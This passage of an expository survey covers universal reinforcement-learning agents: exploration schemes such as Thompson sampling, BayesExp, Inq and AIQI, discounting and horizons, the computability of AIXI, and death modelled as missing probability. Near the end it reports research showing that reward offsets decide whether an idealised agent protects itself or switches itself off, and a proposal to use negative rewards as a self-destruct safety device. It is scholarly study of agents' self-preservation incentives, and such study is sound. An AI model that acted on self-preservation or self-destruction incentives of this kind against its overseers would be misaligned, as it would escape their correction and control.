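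The agent moves down the list only when an observation contradicts its current environment, and it never moves past the true one, so it eventually settles on one environment permanently. Suppose the best policy for this environment kept performing suboptimally in the true one. Then infinitely many bursts would begin at moments when acting correctly for some fixed number $h$ of cycles would reveal the error. With two actions, a burst takes all the correct actions with probability about $2^{-h}$. This probability does not shrink over time, so with probability one some burst succeeds and the agent drops the environment, which contradicts its having settled there. The argument relies on geometric discounting to keep $h$ fixed while the bursts grow longer. Lattimore and Hutter expected the proof to extend to horizons that grow more slowly than $\log t$.

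The bursts of exploration are rare enough not to affect the agent's average value. In $2^{32}$ cycles, the agent starts about 23 of them. If the logarithm is base 2, they last fewer than 400 cycles in total. At one cycle per second, that is under seven minutes of exploration in 136 years.

This makes the theorem nearly worthless within such a lifetime. Suppose the plain environment is first on the list, the locked one is second, and the locked one is the true environment. Bursts don't reach 29 cycles until the agent is $2^{28}$ cycles old, and even then it has to press down 29 times in a row by chance. Its probability of opening the lock within its lifetime is about one in 100 million. The expected number of successful runs doesn't reach 1 until the agent's age in cycles has more than 16,000 digits.

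### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a method for choosing between treatments, or between the arms of a bandit: draw one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, then act as if it were true. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random, using the agent's current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, long enough to cover all but a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining weight, where $\varepsilon_t$ slowly goes to zero.
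3. Draw again.

Thompson sampling solves the problem of the Bayesian agent that never presses the right button. In that example, pressing right always gives a reward of 1 in the good environment (weight 1/3) and ends all rewards in the bad one (weight 2/3). Thompson sampling draws the good environment with probability 1/3 and then presses right. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is 1%, each draw lasts 459 cycles. At one cycle per second, an agent in the good environment needs about 15 minutes on average to discover that right is better. In the bad environment, the same experiment ends all its rewards.

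*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the general proof by dividing the possible draws of an environment $\rho$ into three groups. If the best policy for $\rho$ is nearly the best for the true environment $\mu$, the draw does no harm. If $\rho$ predicts more reward than $\mu$ can give, the agent follows the best policy for $\rho$, earns less than predicted, and $\rho$ loses weight. If $\rho$ predicts too little reward, it loses weight whenever the agent draws a good environment and earns more than $\rho$ predicted. Eventually, nearly every draw leads to a nearly optimal policy.

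The second step makes the agent persistent enough to open locks. Suppose the locked environment has a weight of $2^{-20}$ and the plain one has the rest. These weights don't change until the agent tries a full run, so it needs $2^{20}$ draws on average to draw the locked environment. It then presses down until the lock opens. At 459 cycles a draw, this takes about 15 years. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the wait, which exceeds $2^{32}$ cycles at 24 bits or more.

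Persistence also explains why the agent is not strongly optimal. Suppose it draws a false environment that calls for two exploratory actions in a row. Once it has taken the first, it is certain to take the second, so the agent's value at that point is below the optimum by a fixed amount. In Leike and colleagues' example, this gap is about 0.005 with $\gamma=0.99$, and it recurs forever.

Unlike the other agents in the table, Thompson sampling needs no limit on how fast the horizon grows. The 2011 result for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ concerns averages over time, so it does not contradict this. Suppose that at each age $2^j$ an agent has probability $1/j$ of exploring for the next $2^j$ cycles. The probability that it is exploring goes to zero, so the expected gap can go to zero too. But with probability one it explores infinitely often, and each time its average falls by a fixed amount. Such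 an agent can be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal.

Some later papers blur the distinction between weak asymptotic optimality and optimality in mean. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, as do Cohen and colleagues, but Leike and colleagues proved only that it is optimal in mean and explicitly left the weak version open.

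### Exploring for information

The other approach is to explore where the agent expects to learn most. An observation is informative if it changes the agent's weights. The information gain from a stretch of history $h'$ after $h_{<t}$ is the relative entropy between the new weights and the old ones,

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h_{<t}h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid h_{<t}h')}{w(\nu\mid h_{<t})}.$$

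Flipping a coin that the agent knows to be fair gives unpredictable results but no information in this sense, because every environment to which the agent assigns positive weight predicts the results equally well. The agent therefore does not keep watching noise forever.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp uses this measure to decide when to explore. Leike and Hutter (2017) describe the algorithm in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. The agent calculates the most information it can expect to gain within one effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one action as AIXI would. The threshold goes to zero so slowly that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's life. This is possible only if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

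BayesExp commits itself to each phase of exploration, during which its value may be low, so the theorem gives only weak optimality. Cohen and colleagues' agent Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, avoids the commitment. It considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each a plan for gaining as much information as possible in $m$ cycles. In each cycle it proceeds as follows:

1. For every $m$ and every $k<m$, it finds the best $m$-cycle expedition that could have started $k$ cycles ago.
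2. It takes that expedition's next action with probability
$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$
where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant.
3. With the remaining probability, it takes AIXI's action.

To complete an expedition of $m$ cycles, Inq has to choose it at random $m$ times in a row. At every point during the expedition, Inq will probably return to exploiting what it knows, so its value never drops far once the probability of exploring is small.

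The proof of strong optimality relies on a prior with finite entropy, which Inq has because its weights are proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$. Such a prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. Since Inq might follow any of the most informative expeditions, that probability can go to zero only if even those expeditions stop being informative. Then no plan of any fixed length would yield much more information, and the mixture correctly predicts the results of all such plans, including those the agent never carries out, which is knowledge that AIXI lacks.

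The argument works only if the horizon is bounded, meaning that for any tolerance, a fixed number of cycles covers all but that fraction of the weight on future rewards, whatever the agent's age. If the horizon keeps growing, it may extend beyond the range over which the predictions are accurate. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent can be strongly optimal in that case.

Inq learns quickly when a single action is enough to answer the question. With $\eta=1$, it presses the unexplored right button with a probability of at least 1/2 in each cycle until it knows the answer. But it is very slow to open the lock. At the start of a run, only expeditions of 29 or more cycles are expected to yield information, and their combined probability is at most 1/29. After one press the limit is 1/28, then 1/27, and so on. Ignoring remnants of abandoned expeditions, a full run therefore has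 a probability of at most $1/29!$, or about $10^{-31}$. At one cycle a second, the expected wait is more than $10^{23}$ years. Inq has the strongest guarantee, but in this example it is far slower than Thompson sampling.

Cohen and colleagues also tested approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in small grid worlds, where one cell dispensed a reward with probability 0.75. On a 10-by-10 grid, all three performed about equally well. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. They think Thompson sampling did worse because it often sampled a world in which the dispenser was beyond its planning range of six steps, and then moved at random. Even the larger grid has only 400 cells, far fewer than the number of different images a camera can produce.

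### Predicting returns instead of percepts

AIXI, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all plan with models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, which predicts only how much reward will follow each of its actions. The quantity it predicts is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in the next $H$ cycles, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. AIQI then works as follows:

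1. For each possible action, a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors gives probabilities for the return.
2. With probability $1-\tau$, the agent takes the action with the highest expected return.
3. With probability $\tau$, it takes a random action.

The agent predicts what would happen if it took a given action now and then behaved as usual. As these predictions become accurate, it chooses the best action given its own later behaviour. If no single change of action would help much at any point it might reach, its whole policy must be nearly optimal.

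The agent learns the return for cycle $t$ only after cycle $t+H-1$. AIQI therefore keeps $N$ separate predictors, where $N$ is at least $H$, and uses them in rotation. Each predictor is used for only every $N$th return, so its previous return is always complete before it predicts the next.

The other complication is self-reference. A Bayesian predictor is guaranteed to learn the truth only if its prior gives the truth positive weight, a condition known as a **grain of truth**. AIXI meets this condition if the environment is computable. For AIQI, the truth includes the agent's own future behaviour, which depends on its predictor, so the predictor's class must contain a correct account of an agent that uses the same predictor. AIQI is not computable, so a class of computable return-predictors may not contain one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the condition is hard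 to meet for any rich class.

The known solution is a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses the class of all return-predictors that a program with such an oracle can estimate, and assumes that such a program can estimate the environment too. AIQI's own behaviour then falls within the class, provided the agent may break ties at random.

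By the theorem, given a grain of truth, AIQI can be configured for every $\varepsilon>0$ so that the gap between its value and the best value eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$, with probability one. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, an exploration rate of 0.0001, returns rounded to 10,000 levels, a return horizon of 917 cycles and 1,307 predictors are sufficient. The gap need not vanish, because the agent never stops taking some random actions.

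The same constant exploration replaces the bursts, so every finite sequence of actions, including 29 presses of down, occurs by chance infinitely often. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* had reported that such simple exploration was asymptotically optimal only in much more restricted classes. AIQI shows that it can be enough in general environments if one accepts a small permanent loss. But with these settings and two actions, the probability of randomly pressing down 29 times in a row is about $10^{-125}$.

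AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from another policy's exploration, because it would learn that policy's returns instead of its own. In the paper's counterexample, the other policy rarely completes a sequence of actions that leads to a high reward. AIQI concludes that the first action of the sequence is bad and avoids it, although always repeating that action would be best.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns one model of the environment and another of its own policy, and picks the action with the highest value under both. The original proof of its optimality needed unjustified assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* also adds a fixed rate of random actions to Self-AIXI and proves strong asymptotic ε-optimality without those assumptions, as long as the true environment and the agent's policy belong to the classes the agent considers. The achievable ε depends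 on the exploration rate.

### No rates, no programs and too many actions

None of these theorems limits how long the agent takes to come close to the best value. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large. The proof for Inq gives one explicit bound, on how much Inq explores. The expected number of cycles in which Inq follows a new one-cycle expedition with probability above 1% is at most $10^4\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)/w(\mu)$, where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior. If the environment's rules take 1,000 bits to describe, $1/w(\mu)$ alone is about $2^{1000}$.

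None of the agents is computable in its general form. The best available result is for Leike and Hutter's version of BayesExp, which is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses at the agent's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled. An agent can be computable for a smaller class of environments, as Inq is for a finite class of computable environments.

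All the theorems fix finite sets of actions $A$ and percepts $E$ and then let time $t$ grow without limit, so they guarantee nothing while $t\ll|A\times E|$. Lattimore and Hutter warn that their burst agent may not work with countably infinite sets of actions, though their negative results still hold for such sets.

Having many possible actions is a bigger problem for random exploration than for other kinds of exploration. The proof for AIQI requires the agent's prediction error to fall below a threshold that shrinks as the number of actions, $|A|$, grows. With the settings above, the threshold is about $10^{-1682}$ for two actions and about $10^{-3900000}$ when the actions are $2^{32768}$ possible pictures.

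With Thompson sampling, the wait depends on the weights of the environments instead. If 29 all-white pictures in a row opened the lock, and that environment had a weight of $2^{-20}$, the wait would still be about 15 years, regardless of how many other pictures the agent could send.

But Thompson sampling can also go a whole lifetime without reward when it has very many actions to choose from. Leike and colleagues describe a class of bandits in which the first arm always pays slightly less than 1, one unknown arm pays 1, and all others pay 0. Suppose the first arm pays 0.995, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and there are $2^{32768}$ arms. A Bayesian agent that gives these bandits equal weight pulls the first arm forever and loses half a percent of the attainable reward. Thompson sampling never pulls the first arm, because it isn't the best one in any of these bandits. It tries one unknown arm after another,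 and its lifetime will almost certainly end before it earns anything. Inq would nearly always pull the first arm too, since it expects almost no information from a single try of another arm.

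## Lifetime, discounting and the infinite horizon

The exploring agents with proofs of asymptotic optimality live forever, while the agent in Hutter's chain of size assumptions dies after $m=2^{32}$ cycles. Letting $m$ go to infinity would free designers from having to name a lifetime, which they seldom know in advance because, as Hutter points out, how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how well it performs. But an agent that plans for an infinite life can do far worse than one that plans for a finite life of any length.

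### The agent that never takes its holiday

In Hutter's example, $s$ consecutive days of work entitle the agent to $s^2$ days of holiday. A day of work earns 0 and a day of holiday earns 1. The best plan for a lifetime of $m$ days is to do all the work first, for $s$ days, where $s+s^2=m$. With 110 days to live, the agent works for 10 days and rests for 100, which earns 100. An agent that instead alternates two days of work with four days of holiday earns only about 73.

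In a life of $2^{32}$ cycles, the agent works for about 65,500 cycles, or 18 hours at one cycle a second, and then rests for 136 years. The longer it lives, the closer its average reward comes to 1. But the working period also grows, roughly as the square root of the lifetime $m$, so an agent with an infinite lifetime never stops working and receives no reward, which is the worst possible result.

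Hutter defined the immortal agent's action as one that the agent would choose for arbitrarily long lifetimes. With finitely many actions, at least one always meets this definition, so the limit exists. Here that action is always to work. The problem is that as $m$ grows, the best attainable average approaches 1, but the policies that attain it approach a policy that earns 0.

The informed agent makes the same mistake, so it is not a failure of learning either. Hutter expected AIXI to discover the rule by trial and error and then postpone its holiday in the same way.

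### Horizons that move with the agent

Chess programs usually look a fixed number of moves ahead from the current position. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example where this approach fails badly. As in the environment where an immortal agent always gains by waiting one more cycle, there is a single reward that grows with delay, here $t/(t+1)$ if claimed in cycle $t$. An agent that looks two cycles ahead can claim 1/2 now or 2/3 in the next cycle, so it waits. In the next cycle it chooses between 2/3 and 3/4, and waits again. The agent never claims the reward, although in every cycle it plans to do so in the next.

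A horizon that grows with age can fail too. Hutter warned in 2002 that an agent that plans up to cycle $t^2$ at age $t$ may perform very poorly, and the holiday example shows why. After 99 days of work, the agent looks ahead to day 10,000. Its best plan is to work one more day and then rest for 9,900 days. The next day it looks ahead to day 10,201, and its best plan is again to work one more day and then rest, now for 10,100 days.

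Both agents keep revising their plans, which makes them time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly when this can happen. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent of age $k$ gives to the reward in cycle $t$. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights at different ages are proportional:

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

If the ratio between the weights of two cycles changed with the agent's age, the agent would reverse some choices between a reward in one cycle and a reward in the other as it aged. Many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but would rather have \$100 today than \$110 tomorrow. Weights of $1/(1+\text{delay in days})$ produce this reversal. Thirty days ahead, the \$110 is worth 3.44 and the \$100 is worth 3.23, but on the day the \$100 is due, the \$110 is worth 55 and the \$100 is worth 100.

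If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent kind. If each cycle instead has a weight $\gamma_t$ that doesn't depend on the agent's age, any sequence of weights is consistent. A known lifetime is one example, with weight 1 up to cycle $m$ and 0 afterwards.

### Discounting as a belief about survival

Lattimore and Hutter note that one can justify geometric discounting by assuming that the agent dies with probability $1-\gamma$ in every cycle. The same interpretation works for any weights that never increase, provided the agent's actions don't affect its survival. The weight of a cycle is then proportional to the probability that the agent is alive in it, and the drop from one weight to the next gives the risk of death.

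The length of an agent's effective horizon depends on what share of the remaining discount weight may lie beyond it. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) sets this share at one half and compares several kinds of discounting. The table applies this definition to an agent that is $2^{24}$ cycles old, or 194 days at one cycle per second.

| Discounting | Weight of cycle $t$ | Half the weight lies within | Implied risk of death per cycle |
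|---|---|---|---|
| Known lifetime | 1 up to $2^{32}$, then 0 | 68 years | none before the end |
| Geometric | $0.99^t$ | 69 seconds | 1 in 100 |
| Square-root | $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | 95 minutes | 1 in 8,200 |
| Quadratic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | 194 days | 1 in 8.4 million |
| Near-harmonic | $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ | 8.9 million years | 1 in 15 million |
| Universal | $2^{-K(t)}$ | grows faster than any computable function | no such reading |

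**Geometric discounting** gives the agent the same horizon at every age. With $\gamma=0.99$, 99% of the weight lies in the next 459 cycles. The agent is immortal in the mathematics, but it plans as if it had a 1% chance of dying in each cycle. Its expected remaining life would then be 100 cycles, less than two minutes, and its chance of surviving the first $2^{16}$ cycles would be about $10^{-286}$.

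This stops the endless postponement. In the holiday example, the agent works for 11 days, rests for 121 and starts again, so it earns an average of 11/12 per day. It loses the remaining 1/12 because its horizon is short.

The loss can be much larger. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that averages 0.1 for 90 cycles while it searches for the best behaviour and then earns 1 forever. The searching agent is ahead after 162 cycles, and over a long life it earns almost twice as much. Yet its geometrically discounted value is higher only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.991. A larger $\gamma$ postpones the problem, because for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. In Hutter's example, a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. And as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent works longer and longer before its first holiday, as it does when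 $m$ goes to infinity.

**Power-law discounting** makes the horizon grow in proportion to age. With the quadratic weights, half the weight always lies within a period equal to the agent's present age. Hutter found this appealing because people of age $k$ rarely plan more than about $k$ years ahead. In the holiday example, the agent's working periods grow roughly as $\sqrt t$, so its average reward approaches 1. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tests different discount functions on an informed agent and likewise attributes a discount function's effectiveness to time consistency and a growing horizon.

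Power-law weights depend on an exponent, even though they contain no fixed number of cycles. With $t^{-1.1}$ instead of roughly $t^{-2}$, half the weight is spread over a future period 1,023 times the agent's age, which is 544 years for an agent 194 days old. The weights also depend on when the agent's life began, since restarting the count at 1 makes an old agent short-sighted again.

An agent that looks ahead a fixed multiple of its age can behave differently from one with quadratic weights, although Hutter thought their behaviour would be qualitatively the same. If a reward of $t/(t+1)$ can be claimed only once, in any cycle $t$, the agent with the age-based cut-off waits forever. The agent with quadratic weights claims the reward in the first cycle, where its weighted value is 1/4, compared with 1/9 in the second.

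Hutter preferred **universal discounting**, with weights $2^{-K(t)}$. These weights give the longest horizon of any that have a finite sum and that a program can approximate from below. An environment can also reproduce the effect of steeper discounting by making its later rewards smaller, so universal discounting rules out less than the other choices do.

These weights depend on the complexity of a cycle's number rather than its distance. The number $2^{100}$ has a short description, so cycle $2^{100}$ can outweigh a typical cycle in the agent's first year. The weights therefore can't be survival probabilities, which never rise over time. They also violate the condition, common in theorems about discounting, that weights never increase. The formula has no fixed time scale, though the choice of universal computer determines which cycles matter most.

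### Average reward

One could also drop the weights and rank policies by their average reward over an infinite life. This assumes the agent will certainly survive forever. It works better than Hutter's infinite limit in the holiday example, where an agent that works one day and rests one, then works two and rests four, then works three and rests nine, and so on, has an average reward that approaches 1.

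But the rewards in any finite initial period don't affect the average. An agent that wastes its first 136 years and then behaves perfectly has the same average as one that behaves perfectly from the start, at least in environments where the delay does no lasting harm. For an agent that lives only $2^{32}$ cycles, the average therefore doesn't depend on any reward it receives in its lifetime.

The average may also not converge. If the rewards come in runs of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. One can try to distinguish policies with equal averages by summing the differences between each policy's rewards and the average, but in general environments that sum may not converge either.

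Hutter proved that the average reward over the first $m$ cycles and the discounted value from cycle $t$ onwards have the same limit as $m$ and $t$ grow, provided both limits exist. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards and any positive weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

Whether the limits exist depends on the horizon. When rewards come in runs of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average approaches 1/2. The geometrically discounted value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because a fixed horizon eventually fits inside a single run. The quadratically discounted value approaches 1/2, because its horizon covers more and more runs. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, a limit for the average guarantees one for the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to age, a limit for the discounted value guarantees one for the average.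 Power-law discounting meets both conditions.

The theorem compares two ways of scoring the same rewards. The choice of discounting still matters, because agents with different discount weights choose different actions and so receive different rewards.

Legg and Hutter proposed avoiding explicit discounting without averaging by admitting only environments whose total reward is bounded. Each environment then determines how much early and late rewards count. Lattimore and Hutter call this elegant, but note that a discount function lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

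### Age against horizon

A second problem with a long horizon concerns learning. In December 2000, Hutter objected that the mixture $\xi$ had been shown to approximate the true environment $\mu$ well over the agent's horizon only when the agent's age is much greater than that horizon.

The bound on prediction errors limits the expected sum of the relative entropies of all cycles, which measure how far $\xi$ is from $\mu$, to about 693 if the environment's rules take 1,000 bits. If the agent's life is divided into blocks of 459 cycles, the 99% horizon for $\gamma=0.99$, at most about 34,700 blocks can have an expected relative entropy above 0.02. In all the others, the root-mean-square error in the probability of any event is at most 0.1. Even if the blocks above 0.02 all came first, they would be over after 184 days at one cycle per second.

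If the horizon is the agent's whole remaining life, that life is a single block, which may contain nearly all of the 693, so the bound no longer guarantees accurate forecasts. Suppose that two buttons swap their rewards in cycle $2^{31}$, and that this extra rule takes 20 bits. No experience in the first 68 years can reveal the swap, and a mixture that contains the environments with and without it will give the one with the swap about a millionth of the other's probability. This doesn't affect a 194-day-old agent that looks 459 cycles ahead, but an agent that plans for all $2^{32}$ cycles will be almost certain of a forecast that is wrong for the second half of its life.

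The assumption that death is far away, $t\ll m$, conflicts with the condition for trusting $\xi$. At an age of $2^{24}$ cycles, the agent's remaining life is 255 times as long as its past. Its past is 255 times as long as its remaining life only in about the last six months before it dies. Quadratic discounting doesn't resolve this conflict, since its horizon always equals the agent's age. The square-root weights do, because at $2^{24}$ cycles 99% of their weight lies within about the next 37,700 cycles, less than 1/400 of the agent's age.

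The objection is weaker for the agent's own policy, because AIXI eventually learns that policy's value. This holds for any horizon, provided the discount weights have a finite sum. The relative entropies also have a finite sum, so the total of those still to come shrinks to zero, even over an infinite future. However, the theorem does not give a time by which AIXI's estimate becomes accurate.

Hutter's own reply, in 2000, was that errors about the distant future might act like random disturbances, with less and less influence on the present choice. He could prove this for factorisable environments, which consist of independent episodes. The agent's present action doesn't affect later episodes, so a wrong forecast about them changes the value of every present action by the same amount. The holiday example is the opposite case, because the reason to work today is a reward that may come much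 later.

### The conjecture about weakly separable environments

Hutter conjectured that letting the horizon go to infinity leads AIXI to behave correctly in all "weakly separable" environments. He had introduced several properties that might make it possible to prove bounds on an agent's value, and he ordered them roughly by generality. The restrictive ones, such as consisting of independent episodes, make an environment strongly separable. The general ones make it weakly separable, and he gave three examples:

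- An environment is **farsighted** if the informed agent's action settles down as the lifetime grows.
- It is **asymptotically learnable** if the share of cycles in which AIXI and the informed agent would act differently goes to zero.
- It is **relevant** if it matters for artificial intelligence, a property that Hutter left undefined.

Neither of the first two conditions is enough on its own. The holiday environment is farsighted, because the informed agent works today for every sufficiently long lifetime. If AIXI imitates the informed agent there, as Hutter expected, the environment is also asymptotically learnable, even though both agents earn nothing. Hutter remarked that the example is highly nonlocal in time and so "may violate one of our weak separability conditions", but he didn't say which.

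As Hutter stated it, the conjecture is too vague to prove or refute. He said he used "weakly" and "strongly" separable in a qualitative sense. In 2008 Legg described a related problem Hutter had left open, which was to define the classes of environments exactly and find the conditions under which universal agents converge to optimal behaviour in them. Legg's taxonomy supplied many of the definitions and identified classes of environments that have self-optimising agents, but this leaves open what happens when the lifetime itself is infinite.

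Hutter was also unsure how much the choice of horizon mattered. He suggested that any large and simple horizon might do, but he also allowed that the choice could become a central problem for planning in any AI system.

### What an infinite horizon adds to incomputability

No program can compute AIXI's actions, whatever its horizon, but some incomputable problems are harder than others. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, measured the difference with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels:

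- $\Delta^0_1$ contains the computable problems.
- $\Delta^0_2$ contains the limit-computable ones, which a program can solve by guesses that eventually settle.
- $\Delta^0_3$ contains those that become limit-computable for a machine with an oracle that tells it whether any ordinary program halts.
- $\Delta^0_4$ requires a stronger oracle, one that can also tell whether programs using the first oracle halt.

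Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary program could approximate it and it would be useless as a guide to practice. They found these upper limits on the difficulty of choosing an action:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent, finite or infinite horizon | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_1$ |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
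| AIXI, infinite horizon, original definition | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, recursive definition | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |

The finite-lifetime entries treat the lifetime $m$ as an input. For a single fixed $m$, the best policy is a finite table that some program could store, although nobody knows which table is correct.

Exact optimality is harder than approximate optimality because two actions can have exactly the same value, and we can never confirm that they are equal by approximating their values more closely. An agent that accepts a loss of $\varepsilon$ can stop comparing the actions once the approximations are good enough. This tolerance can tend to zero over time.

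An infinite horizon adds no difficulty for the informed agent, provided the environment never stops producing percepts and a program can compute the discount weights. The calculation can end once the remaining weight is negligible. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon$ of 2%, 459 cycles are enough.

How computable AIXI is depends on how one defines value over an infinite future. Hutter's original definition takes the expected reward over $m$ cycles, counting only the futures that last that long, and then lets $m$ go to infinity. Some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, so increasing $m$ can lower the result as well as raise it. This moves AIXI up one level in the arithmetical hierarchy, and for some universal computers even the ε-optimal version is no longer limit-computable.

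The recursive definition adds each reward when it arrives, whether or not the environment continues afterwards. Since rewards are never negative, the sum never decreases as the calculation includes more future steps, so a program can approximate it from below, and the infinite horizon adds no further difficulty.

The recursive definition of expected reward is also the better one. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives 0.001 and is followed by zeros forever. An agent that uses the original definition chooses the second action, because that definition counts only futures that never end. In 2017 Leike and Hutter adopted the recursive definition throughout, which removed the distinction between finite and infinite lifetimes from their results. Those results require only that a program can approximate the discount weights from below, so they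 also cover Hutter's universal discount, even though its horizon grows faster than any computable function.

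## Death, and exploration by agents that can die

An agent with a fixed lifetime dies in cycle $m$ whatever it does. Discount weights can represent a risk of death in every cycle, but only if the agent can't influence that risk. A model of a robot that can walk off a cliff needs a probability of death that depends on the robot's history and latest action. AIXI's definition already contains a quantity of this kind, for purely technical reasons.

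### Missing probability

AIXI's mixture contains semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one, because no program can tell in general which other programs will stop producing percepts. The missing amount is the semimeasure loss:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this loss as the probability that the agent dies in cycle $t$. A policy needs a percept to choose the next action, so if none arrives, the agent never perceives or acts again. Because the loss depends on the history and the action, a semimeasure can describe any pattern of risks, such as a constant 1% chance of death per cycle or a cliff that kills the agent only if it jumps.

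One can also picture death as a state that the agent never leaves. Martin and colleagues add a special percept to the environment that has reward 0, occurs with the missing probability, and repeats forever once it appears. They prove that every policy has the same value in this environment as in the original, because histories without the special percept contribute the same amount to both values and the special percept adds only zeros. AIXI therefore acts as if death meant a reward of 0 in every later cycle, although its definition doesn't set a reward for death.

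### Why the zero point of the rewards matters

Subtracting a constant from all rewards doesn't affect an agent that can't die, because the value of every policy falls by the same amount. It can affect a mortal agent, because death still counts as 0.

A small environment from Wyeth and Hutter shows the effect. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but half the time it kills the agent before the reward arrives. Cycle $t$ has the weight $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes the safe action has a value of 1. An agent that always takes the risky one receives its reward in cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is

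$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t}=\tfrac23.$$

Suppose the agent can also switch itself off, which ends the interaction at once and has a value of 0. The table gives the value of each policy after subtracting a constant from both rewards. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Policy | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards 0.1 and 1.1 | Rewards −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | **1** | 0.1 | −2 |
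| Always risky | 0.67 | **0.37** | −0.33 |
| Switch off at once | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Martin and colleagues proved that if rewards are never negative, an informed agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided some other action has a positive value. They also proved that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes a certainly fatal action as soon as one is available.

The middle column shows that the agent's attitude to risk can change well before its rewards turn negative. In this environment, the risky action becomes better once the constant exceeds 1/2. So when the agent can die, the lower limit on rewards also determines how strongly it protects itself.

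Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent with such rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a hard design problem.

### Survival as evidence of safety

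An informed agent knows the risk of death from each action, but AIXI has to estimate it from a history in which it has never died. This biases its estimates downward.

Every risky environment $\mu$ has a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, in which the percept probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Each time the agent survives a cycle with a risk $r$ of death, the weight of $\mu$ relative to its twin is multiplied by $1-r$, so it never grows. Only the agent's death would be evidence for $\mu$ over its twin, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

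Suppose the true risk is 1% per cycle and the agent starts with equal weights for the two environments. If it survives 1,000 cycles, or about 17 minutes at one cycle a second, its weight for the risky environment falls to about 1 in 23,000. It then puts its risk of dying in the next cycle at about 1 in 2.3 million. This is correct Bayesian reasoning, since only about one agent in 23,000 survives that long in the risky environment, but an agent that does is almost certain, wrongly, that it is in the safe one.

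The general theorem covers every computable environment with some risk of death. Whatever actions AIXI takes, its estimated probability of dying in the next cycle goes to zero with probability one. If the risk is constant, this statement is vacuous, because the agent is certain to die eventually and no infinite history remains. The proof is more informative because it bounds the total expected squared distance between AIXI's mixture and the safe twin by $\ln 2\cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$, averaged over histories in which the agent survives.

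The theorem concerns only the path that AIXI follows. Suppose one action keeps AIXI away from a cliff and the other takes it over the edge to certain death. If it never jumps, it gains no evidence against the environment in which jumping is fatal. It can therefore become certain that it will live forever and still believe that a jump would kill it. But if it repeatedly survives a danger, it comes to see that danger as harmless.

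### Whether AIXI can foresee its own destruction

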